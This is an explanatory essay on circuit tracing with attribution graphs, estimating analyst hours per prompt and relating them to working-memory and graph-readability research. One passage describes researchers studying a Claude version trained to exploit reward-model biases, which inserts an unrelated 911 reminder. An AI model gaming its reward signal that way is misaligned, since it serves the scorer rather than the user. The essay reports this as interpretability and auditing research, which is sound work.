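# The limits of human comprehension in reading large circuit explanations

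## Attribution graphs and what it means to read one

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model gave a particular output on a particular prompt. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can understand. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in two companion papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

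The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal parts that were active on one prompt and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output. The full diagram is far too large to take in. An analyst cuts it down, works out what the parts represent, and merges many of them before arriving at an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues count managing this cognitive load among the fundamental challenges of interpretability. What the graphs contain and what the analyst does with them determine whether this load also sets the limit on what circuit explanations can do.

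### Neurons, features and transcoders

Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) use many artificial neurons to process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

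In vision models, researchers pieced together circuits from neurons that seemed to represent meaningful visual concepts. Neurons in language models proved harder to interpret because they are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron becomes active for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. As a result, each neuron takes part in many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when one is really firing. Not everyone accepts that neurons are unreadable, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, built some of their graphs from raw neurons.

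Circuit tracing gets around the problem by training a second, much wider network to imitate the MLPs. The units of this second network are called features. A feature is a unit that becomes active for a recognisable kind of content, such as the word "digital", the state of Texas or talk about basketball. The imitating network is a transcoder. Given an MLP's input $h$, it computes the activities $z$ of its features and from them a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the MLP's output:

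$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ detects one pattern in the input, and the function $f$ sets weak responses to zero. Each feature that is still active then adds its own fixed vector, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, to the transcoder's prediction in proportion to its activity. Training penalises both the gap between the prediction and the MLP's true output and the amount of feature activity, so the transcoder learns to account for each input with a few active features. This is possible because it has so many features to choose from. Hanna and colleagues put the usual ratio of features to input dimensions at 32 or more.

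The simplest arrangement uses one transcoder per MLP. Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. In a comparison on the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model really does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the shorter graph hides that.

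For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active at each token, fewer than one in a hundred thousand.

### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by the transcoder's predictions. Analysts study it because its parts are easier to read, but it is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for the 18-layer model on prompts where the original gave the correct next token the highest probability, but less than 80%. With their largest transcoder, the two models had the same most likely next token half the time. Small errors at each layer feed into the next and compound.

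For any single prompt, the researchers can correct the transcoders' errors. They run the original model, record the error in each transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed correction. They also copy over the attention patterns from the original run. The resulting *local* replacement model matches the original's outputs exactly, but only on that prompt, since the corrections would be wrong for any other.

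Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs. The way the local replacement model is built does not guarantee faithfulness, because it can match the original model's outputs through different mechanisms. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model at work on its prompt. It has four kinds of node:

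- Input nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position. A feature that is active at two positions gives two nodes.
- Error nodes, which stand for the corrections, that is, the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. They contribute to later nodes, but nothing leads into them and nobody can interpret them.
- Output nodes, one for each of the likeliest next tokens.

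On some prompts, error nodes make up so much of the graph that it can't explain the model's output. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for password-stealing software, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ and carries a number, the direct contribution of one to the other:

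$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, which is how much the target's input changes per unit of change in the source's activity. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature has activity 3 and a weight of 1 onto the same target. The edges then have values of 2 and 3. If nothing else feeds the target, its total input is 5, and it becomes active if 5 is above its threshold. An edge is negative when one feature suppresses another.

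In an ordinary transformer this sum would be wrong, and attention is a main reason. How much information moves from one position to another depends on a comparison of their contents. A change in a source feature can therefore alter both the information available and the share of it that moves, so the joint effect of two sources may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by freezing attention, so the share that moved from position 9 to position 10 in the original run stays constant throughout the analysis. They also freeze the numbers by which the model rescales its residual stream, and the transcoder features already replace the nonlinear step inside each MLP. Only multiplication by constants and addition remain between one feature and the next, so the contributions add up exactly.

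The drawback is that the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. For example, given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but that explains very little, because the interesting step is how attention picked out the name that had followed "Aunt" before.

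### How large the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position. At Haiku's average of 235, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes. Each can in principle contribute to any other at a later layer and the same or a later position, which allows for more than a million edges. The researchers do report millions of edges for short prompts. Doubling the length of the prompt roughly doubles the nodes and quadruples the possible edges.

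Before anyone reads the graph, a pruning algorithm deletes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. With the original settings, it typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once". Using the small open model Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues got graphs of about 585 features at one pruning setting and 40 to 80 at a much stricter one.

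### What the analyst does

The pruned graph is the starting point for a person at a screen. The interface that Anthropic's team built, and that the public tools have inherited, shows the whole graph in one pane. Others hold the connections of the selected node, examples of text for the selected feature, and a smaller graph that the analyst assembles along the way. The work consists of five activities, which in practice overlap:

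1. Inspecting features. The analyst selects a node and looks at the passages of text on which that feature is most active, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and its strongest connections.
2. Labelling. The analyst gives the feature a short description. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and features in late layers tend to promote particular words (the convention is to label these "say Austin", "say a capital" and so on). Both are fairly easy. The middle layers hold more abstract features, which take more work.
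3. Grouping. The analyst merges nodes that play a similar role on the prompt into a supernode and treats it as one.
4. Tracing paths. The analyst follows the strong edges between the output and the prompt, looking for chains of steps that would account for the answer.
5. Intervening. The analyst changes the activity of a feature or supernode inside the original model and checks whether the effects match what the graph predicts.

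Only the last of these touches the original model. Everything before it yields a hypothesis about the model, drawn from the stand-in.

### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and we can't tell which from the output alone.

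Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph and examined its features. Some were active for Dallas, others for Texas, and others for the word "capital", while others promoted the names of capital cities in general or Austin in particular. They merged these features into supernodes to get a short diagram. In it, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", which feeds "say Austin", and "capital" feeds "say a capital", which also feeds "say Austin". The graph showed both the two-step route and a shortcut that did not depend on the intermediate step, and the model apparently uses both at once.

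The researchers settled on their labels and groups before they ran any interventions. They then suppressed each supernode in Haiku itself by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and the results fit the diagram. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, barely changed the "say a capital" features, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital city.

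The team also tested replacing the middle step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though those that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

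Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B. In their saved graph, the explanation consists of 26 selected nodes, and six features at the word "Dallas", spread from layer 4 to layer 20, make up the Texas group. They intervened strongly, multiplying the activity of the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top prediction at 30%.

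These results are good evidence that both models form an intermediate representation of the state and use it. They are much weaker evidence that the rest of the graph is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, since they usually push whole supernodes at once, check only the direction of the effect, and report the layer at which the push worked best. A graph makes far more detailed predictions than these tests check. Each graph also covers only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, 2025), a joint review by several research groups, compares such graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it stores facts about capitals in general.

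The Dallas example is also unusually favorable. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Open tools and other models

The method soon spread beyond Anthropic. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic announced a free library, circuit-tracer, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. The library's first demonstrations used Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, hosts a version that needs no programming, and within months its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library called Attribute. The interpretability company Goodfire made its own version for GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, and described it in *Replicating circuit tracing for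 a simple mechanism*.

As researchers trained transcoders for larger models, the *circuit-tracer* library added support for them. Its PyPI page now lists Alibaba's Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 billion and Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion. Google DeepMind (2025) released transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models that December, but the *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face offers full cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used Qwen-3 for what they call the largest such study on open models. On the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", they found that features for "accountant" were already active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "an".

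Others have changed the method itself. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added nodes for attention, which address the "Aunt Sally" problem by showing why one position attends to another. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes these graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image-generating models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes both pictures and text. In the vision-language work, human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues likewise described labelling features and forming supernodes as "highly manual processes", and they did not yet know how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of a task.

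## The hours it takes to explain one prompt

Making an attribution graph takes far less time than reading one. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a program that generates the graph for a short factual sentence, measures how its features respond to related sentences, and sorts them into supernodes. The whole run takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor. Training the transcoders requires far more resources. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that storing the activity of a one-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of text alone takes over 130 terabytes. But researchers only have to train the transcoders once per model, while they have to read a new graph for every prompt.

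The bottleneck is therefore the hours a trained person needs, for each prompt, to get from a pruned graph to an account of how the model reached its output. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and that people need practice to become proficient with it. They also found the raw graph data "not particularly useful on its own," so a newcomer can't easily work without the interface.

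### Where the estimates come from

Papers on circuit tracing usually give a reading time of between one hour and "a few hours". These figures come from two texts Anthropic published on 27 March 2025 and from one recorded conversation.

The figure of one to two hours comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who were comparing attribution graphs with an older approach in which researchers guess at a mechanism and then build a test for each guess. They write that a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. This holds only when attribution graphs work, and validation can take longer. They considered this fast, since starting a research project from scratch takes far more time.

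Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the announcement for general readers, gives a looser figure of "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. It doesn't break that figure down. The extra time may cover the interventions, or the figure may be the same impression stated more roughly.

The third figure, about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer, appears in Birardi and Paulo. They cite a spoken remark from *Attribution graphs for dummies*, a video panel with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, along with Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda.

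None of the three figures is a measurement, and nobody published a log of working times, a count of analysts or a rule for when a reading is finished. The figures also aren't independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen worked on the original paper and sat on the panel. They helped invent the method, so their speed is probably a poor guide to anyone else's. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists systematic timing of this kind of work among the field's open problems.

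The one-to-two-hour figure has also changed meaning as others cited it. Patel and colleagues, citing the same passage, write that "fully annotating" a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, but the original claim was only that the overall picture becomes clear in that time. Labelling all 585 or so features in one of their larger graphs within one to two hours would leave 6 to 12 seconds for each. In the 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, people had grouped only 34 features on average, into six or seven supernodes.

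Researchers now cite the estimate mainly as a reason to automate the work. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues introduce their automated system by observing that experts need hours of manual analysis to get a safety-relevant insight from a graph. People who build such systems have some reason to give a high estimate, just as the inventors of the method had some reason to give a low one. One to two hours is a reasonable working figure for an expert reading the graph of a short prompt, if the graph is readable and validation time is excluded.

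### What one explanation costs

Many graphs turn out not to be readable. At the one-in-four success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported, an analyst goes through three failures, on average, for each success. If a successful reading takes $t$ hours, a failed one takes $f$ hours, and a fraction $p$ of readings succeed, the expected cost of one satisfying explanation is

$$C = t + \frac{1-p}{p}\,f$$

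With $p = 1/4$, this is $t + 3f$. If failures take as long as successes, one explanation takes $4t$, or four to eight hours.

The time spent on failed attempts is the least certain part of the estimate. If an analyst sees within ten minutes that error nodes block an explanation and moves on, the time needed to explain one prompt falls to 1.5 to 2.5 hours. It rises to 7 to 14 hours if the analyst spends twice as long on a failure as on a success. No published data show which is more typical.

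The success rate is also a rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues call it "difficult to quantify precisely", and they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They say that even in their successes, the published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

For a larger project, there is a difference between reading 1,000 prompts and explaining 1,000 prompts:

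| Goal | Graphs read | Satisfying explanations | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | about 250 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.5–1 |
| Explain 1,000 prompts | about 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000–8,000 | 2–4 |

The table assumes that one analyst reads each graph, that each prompt is a few tens of words long, that failed readings take as long as successful ones, and that a quarter of readings succeed. It also assumes that analysts get no faster with practice and do no validation. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours spent entirely on graphs, which most people could not sustain. On these assumptions, one person would need three and a half to seven years to read the 7,000 graphs that Neuronpedia's users generated within a few months.

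Software can reduce the work by choosing which graphs people read. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had one language model annotate the graphs, at about five cents each, and another rate them for interest. They reviewed only the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active on a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", before any mention of water. The model under study continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. At the usual estimate of one to two hours per graph, reading ten takes a person 10 to 20 hours instead of 1,000 to 2,000 for the full set. The saving depends on trusting the second model's ratings, because nobody read the other 990 graphs.

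### One graph, one token, one run

The hours spent on one prompt understate the problem, because a single graph covers the choice of only one token. An answer 300 tokens long involves 300 such choices, and reading a graph for each would take 300 to 600 hours.

In practice, analysts pick the token that matters. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude trained to cater to known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. When asked about top law schools, it listed five and then reminded the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime. The researchers built their graph for the first word of the answer's last paragraph, where the model changed the subject. This worked because the odd behaviour was easy to see, and an answer with nothing visibly wrong offers no such starting point.

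A graph also records only the steps a model took on one input (an execution trace), not the general procedure that produces the right steps for any input (the algorithm). In the example from *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it computes x + y. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. Reading a graph for each would take at least 8,100 hours, so an analyst has to choose a sample, compare the graphs and work out what they have in common.

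A transcoder may use two different features for what is really one step, so graphs from different prompts can look less alike than the computations behind them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of shared mechanism they find across prompts as a lower bound. Missing features are also hard to interpret. They found features for planned rhyme words in about half the poems they examined. Haiku may plan only some of its rhymes, or the transcoder may have no features for the words Haiku planned in the other half.

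Even a large collection of attribution graphs might not reveal the rule a model uses to add numbers. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Graphs of the same task show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of inputs. According to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. Discoveries like the trigonometric one often come from studying many related prompts together.

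Human readings are scarce even for the field's standard example. Birardi and Paulo wanted to swap state capitals across all 50 US states in Gemma-2-2B and compare their program's supernodes with human ones, but the only human-labelled graph available to them was for Dallas. An expert would have needed 49 to 98 hours to label graphs for the other 49 states, so they used Dallas as the target of every swap in the comparison and relied on their program for the other states.

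All these figures are for short prompts. Nobody has estimated how long a person would need to read the graph of a prompt 100 times as long, which has 10,000 times as many possible edges. Anthropic expects that explaining the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning will require improvements to the method and perhaps AI help in interpreting the results.

### From slow reading to a limit on understanding

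Slow reading is not in itself a limit on what people can understand. Four analysts working for a year could produce 1,000 explanations even at the top of the range in the table, and a large AI company could easily pay them. The claim that human comprehension limits what circuit explanations can do is stronger, and it needs an argument with five premises:

1. People can follow only a few connected parts at once.
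2. Shrinking a graph to that size makes it less faithful or adds the analyst's own choices.
3. Faithful explanations grow with the model.
4. Handing the reading to machines does not give people an understanding they can check.
5. Safety requires reading the whole.

If all five premises are true, people can't use circuit explanations to establish that a large model is safe, however many analysts they hire. If one is false, how the conclusion changes depends on which one.

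A better interface made Lindsey and colleagues' graphs usable, which gives some support to the idea that people can follow many connected parts at once with practice and a good display. If they can, reading would still be slow, but there would be no limit to the size of explanation they could understand, and more analysts or better training would yield larger explanations. However, a good interface may only help people find the few parts they can follow.

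Existing diagrams shrink the original graph in ways that make it less faithful or depend on someone's judgement. Lindsey and colleagues describe theirs as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". If software could shrink a graph without either problem, a person who can follow only a few parts might lose nothing, because the software would handle the original graph's size.

The premise that explanations grow with models concerns the future more than the present. If a faithful explanation of a large model's answer is no longer than one for a small model, the four to eight hours needed to explain a prompt need not rise with each new generation. That time would still be a bottleneck, but better tools could permanently reduce it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".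 That is a reason to worry about size, but it comes from one model, so it doesn't show how size changes from one model to the next.

Machines could take over most of the reading if people could check the results without repeating the work, as one can check a long division by multiplying back. Computing time would then replace analysts' hours, and the figures in the table would hardly matter. Without such a check, people reading a machine-written explanation would have to trust a second model in order to understand the first.

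Only the premise about safety concerns what the explanations are for. Without it, the other four could all be true and a person could still read part of a graph, recognise a dangerous mechanism and act on it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath expect that predicting and debugging model behaviour will take a patchwork of tools working at different levels, as in biology, which would not require anyone to read everything. The argument for reading the whole graph is that a partial reading can miss a dangerous mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so an analyst who finds nothing wrong has learned little about whether the model is dangerous. But part of that risk comes from error nodes and missing features, and reading more of the graph would not remove it.

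## How many connected parts a person can follow

The first premise is that people can follow only a few connected parts at once. Psychologists have found that people can hold about four unrelated items in mind, but visualisation researchers have found that people can often trace a path through an on-screen diagram of several dozen nodes.

### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the small store of information a person keeps in mind while using it, such as the carried digits in mental arithmetic. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) gave the best-known estimate of its size, based on tests of short-term memory in which people could remember about seven items.

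Miller reported similar numbers from other researchers' experiments on judgement. In one, listeners heard one tone at a time and had to identify it by number. They never confused two or three tones, but often confused five or more. However many tones they heard, they could sort them into only about six classes without error. The limit was about five for loudness and about four for saltiness. People did better when things differed in more than one way. They could tell apart 10 to 15 positions of a pointer along a line, but 24 positions of a dot in a square. Miller suggested that this may be why people can recognise hundreds of faces. An analyst who has to distinguish "dozens of gradations of refusal features", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, has a task more like identifying tones than recognising faces, though unlike the listeners, the analyst can compare two features side by side.

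The seven items in memory are chunks, which are groups of items that a person treats as one. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 take up four places in memory for someone who sees only digits, but one place for someone who recognizes the last year of the Second World War. Miller argued that by recoding information into chunks in this way, people can hold much more in the same number of places.

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Nelson Cowan (2001) argued that the limit is lower than the rough estimate of seven. People can exceed their basic capacity by rehearsing items or combining them into larger chunks, but when experimenters prevent both, the average is about four chunks. Psychologists still disagree about how to measure the limit. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. Both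 numbers are far smaller than the hundreds of nodes a pruned attribution graph can contain.

Connections are especially easy to forget. Klaus Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list, which suggests they remembered the words but not where each belonged. An analyst working from memory would probably make the same kind of error, remembering that a graph contained features for Texas and for capitals but not which features fed into which.

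### Variables that have to be considered together

Understanding a circuit also means reasoning about how its parts affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues looked for the limit on this kind of reasoning by asking people to interpret statistical interactions (*How many variables can humans process?*, 2005).

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose that fertiliser makes plants grow taller, and that it helps more in the sun than in the shade. Let $y_{11}$ be the height of a plant with fertiliser in the sun and $y_{01}$ the height without fertiliser in the sun, and let $y_{10}$ and $y_{00}$ be the corresponding heights in the shade. The interaction is the difference between the two benefits:

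$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

A three-way interaction is the difference between two two-way interactions, for example one for clay soil and one for sand. Each further variable adds another layer of comparison and, if every variable has two values, doubles the number of heights to compare, from 4 with two variables to 32 with five. The reader can't easily split the problem into smaller ones, because the answer depends on all the variables together.

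The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting such data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the study. Each saw a set of bar graphs and an incomplete description of an interaction among two to five variables, and had to complete the description to match the graphs. The researchers made up the variables so that participants could not group them into familiar chunks.

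Accuracy and speed fell significantly between the three-way and four-way problems, and on the five-way problems the participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalls comments on the four-way problems such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". He also warns that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and so make the wrong decision.

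The edges of an attribution graph add together, so they are easier to reason about than these interactions. An analyst can go through 40 edges one at a time and keep a running total on paper. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues want features that people can interpret independently, because otherwise the analyst would have to think about all of them at once.

Inputs interact again at the threshold where a feature becomes active. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 from "Texas" and 3 from "capital", and needs at least 4 to activate. Neither input is enough alone, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present. Most people can handle a two-way interaction like this. A feature whose five inputs all interacted, like the variables in Halford's hardest problems, would be much harder to understand, at least without notes.

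Adding up edges gives a short explanation only if a few of them supply most of the input. If four edges supply 90% of a feature's input, the analyst can describe those four and leave out little. If 40 edges contribute equally, any four of them account for only a tenth of the input.

### Reading a network from a screen

People can follow considerably more connected parts with a diagram, because they can look at it again instead of remembering it. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested how large a diagram people can use. Twenty-two people with a background in computer science saw 42 networks drawn as node-link diagrams, with dots for nodes and lines for edges. The networks had 25 to 175 nodes, and two, four or six times as many edges as nodes. The participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted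 nodes and report how many nodes lay on it, or answer "unsure". They couldn't click on anything or highlight connections.

The networks became too hard for most people at quite modest sizes:

| Edges per node | Smallest size at which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Edges at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

These thresholds are approximate because the sizes went up in steps of 25 nodes. With six edges per node and 75 or more nodes, participants were right about one time in six, the rate expected from guessing.

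The researchers also recorded brain activity, pupil size and heart rate. On networks that participants found easy, brain activity suggested that they were judging path lengths by eye. On hard ones, it suggested a step-by-step search, with the best path so far kept in memory. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with difficulty, then fell on the hardest networks. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that people had stopped trying, sometimes without answering "unsure". An analyst faced with too large a graph could likewise stop following it and still give an explanation.

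A network can also be drawn as a matrix, in which each node has a row and a column and a filled cell marks an edge, so no lines cross. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared matrices with node-link diagrams on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. The densest had 3,600 edges, or 36 per node. Participants did seven basic tasks, such as finding a particular node, the node with the most connections, or a path between two nodes. On graphs of more than 20 nodes, matrices worked better for most tasks, but finding paths in a matrix was very difficult at any density. Matrices are therefore poorly suited to circuit tracing, because the analyst's main task is to find paths from the prompt to the output.

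*Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks* (Ren, Marusich and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this work online with 600 people. It used sparser networks, one with 20 nodes and 19 edges and the other with 50 nodes and 71 edges. Moving the mouse over a node highlighted its neighbours. Participants answered 16 questions about connections, paths and groups. They were faster and more accurate with node-link diagrams than with matrices, though the advantage was smaller on the larger network. Those using matrices started much slower but steadily caught up, so part of the difficulty was unfamiliarity with the format.

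The researchers chose these sizes to match the work of intelligence analysts, for whom 20 nodes is typical and 50 is close to the maximum. When they receive more data than that, intelligence analysts cut the network down to the key people, and circuit analysts use much the same solution.

The layout of a diagram also matters. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, Helen Purchase tested five properties of drawings, including symmetry, bends and edge crossings, and crossings had the greatest effect. But a better layout helps only up to a point. In a later experiment described by Ren and colleagues, Purchase drew a graph of 17 nodes and 29 edges with eight layout programs, and people did about equally well with all but one.

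In Yoghourdjian and colleagues' experiment, the number of nodes and the total number of crossings generally predicted difficulty better than properties of the path, such as its length. One benefit of cross-layer transcoders is that they shorten paths, but this result suggests that removing or hiding edges should help the reader of a circuit more.

A pruned attribution graph is far larger than the networks in these experiments. One with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges has 40 edges per node, and 70 to 100 times as many edges as the networks at which most of Yoghourdjian's participants began to fail. Stricter pruning can reduce the graph to a readable number of nodes. For one acronym prompt, pruning left 236 nodes at Ameisen and colleagues' loosest setting, 55 at their default and 27 at their strictest. The smaller graphs also explained less. The completeness score, which measures how much of the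 input to important nodes comes from the remaining features, fell from 0.87 at the loosest setting to 0.58 at the strictest.

Circuit analysts can have more time and information than Yoghourdjian's participants, who worked for minutes with unlabelled dots and unweighted edges. An analyst may have hours, and can use labels, the strength of each edge and software that hides most of the graph. The experiments are therefore good evidence that nobody can understand a pruned graph just by looking at it, but much weaker evidence about what a person could work out from it in an afternoon.

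### Whether experts can learn to see circuits in chunks

One objection to the premise is that experts routinely understand very large systems. Programmers navigate programs with millions of lines of code. Strong chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look because they see familiar groups of pieces. Miller mentions musicians with absolute pitch who can identify 50 or 60 tones, where most people manage about six, and admits that he can't explain how. Circuit analysts might develop similar skills. Some may already have them, if a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, as Lindsey and colleagues estimate.

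This kind of expertise depends on chunks that recur unchanged. Strong chess players lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Programmers can treat a function as a single unit because it has a name and does the same job wherever the program uses it.

Features have some of this stability. A feature keeps the same encoder and decoder from one prompt to the next, so an analyst who has seen it before can recognise it. But a small test by Ameisen and colleagues suggests that the same idea often appears as different features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and every "say during" feature they found was active on only some of them. Features also seemed to be more specialised in larger transcoders. A larger, better transcoder may therefore give analysts fewer chances to see the same feature again.

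The useful groups of features also change with the prompt. On a prompt asking for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the researchers grouped three features for the word "digital" because only the word's first letter mattered. On a prompt about cameras, the first letter would probably be irrelevant and an analyst might need to separate the same three features, so having memorised the first grouping would help little.

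Experts may do better learning types of feature than individual features. Studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found features that respond to one of the numbers being added, features that work like entries in a lookup table (such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9), and features that represent properties of the sum. They found the same structure in Haiku and in the 18-layer research model. An analyst who has learned these types can recognise them in a new graph without having seen the individual features before, much as a programmer recognises a loop in an unfamiliar program. However, arithmetic is unusually regular, and nobody has shown that features for law or medicine would fall into so few types.

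### How the interface helps

Ameisen and colleagues designed their interface to let the analyst trace important paths, revisit nodes, and look up what a feature represents only when necessary. Each of its main tools compensates for a limit that psychologists and visualisation researchers have measured.

The first device is selection. When the analyst clicks on a node, the interface shows the edges into and out of it. In a graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges, the average node has 80 edges, which is still a lot. The analyst can pick a strong one, click on the node at the other end and repeat the process. This turns one very hard search into a series of easier ones, and crossings elsewhere in the graph no longer matter. According to Yoghourdjian and colleagues, the few earlier experiments with hundreds or thousands of nodes all similarly let people filter or combine nodes so that only a small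 part of the network was visible.

Pinning reduces the load on memory. With a modified click, the analyst adds a node to a smaller graph that stays on the screen. This graph also keeps the connections between nodes, so the analyst doesn't have to remember which feature feeds which, the kind of information that Oberauer's participants lost first. The analyst can also merge pinned nodes into a supernode, which works as an on-screen chunk.

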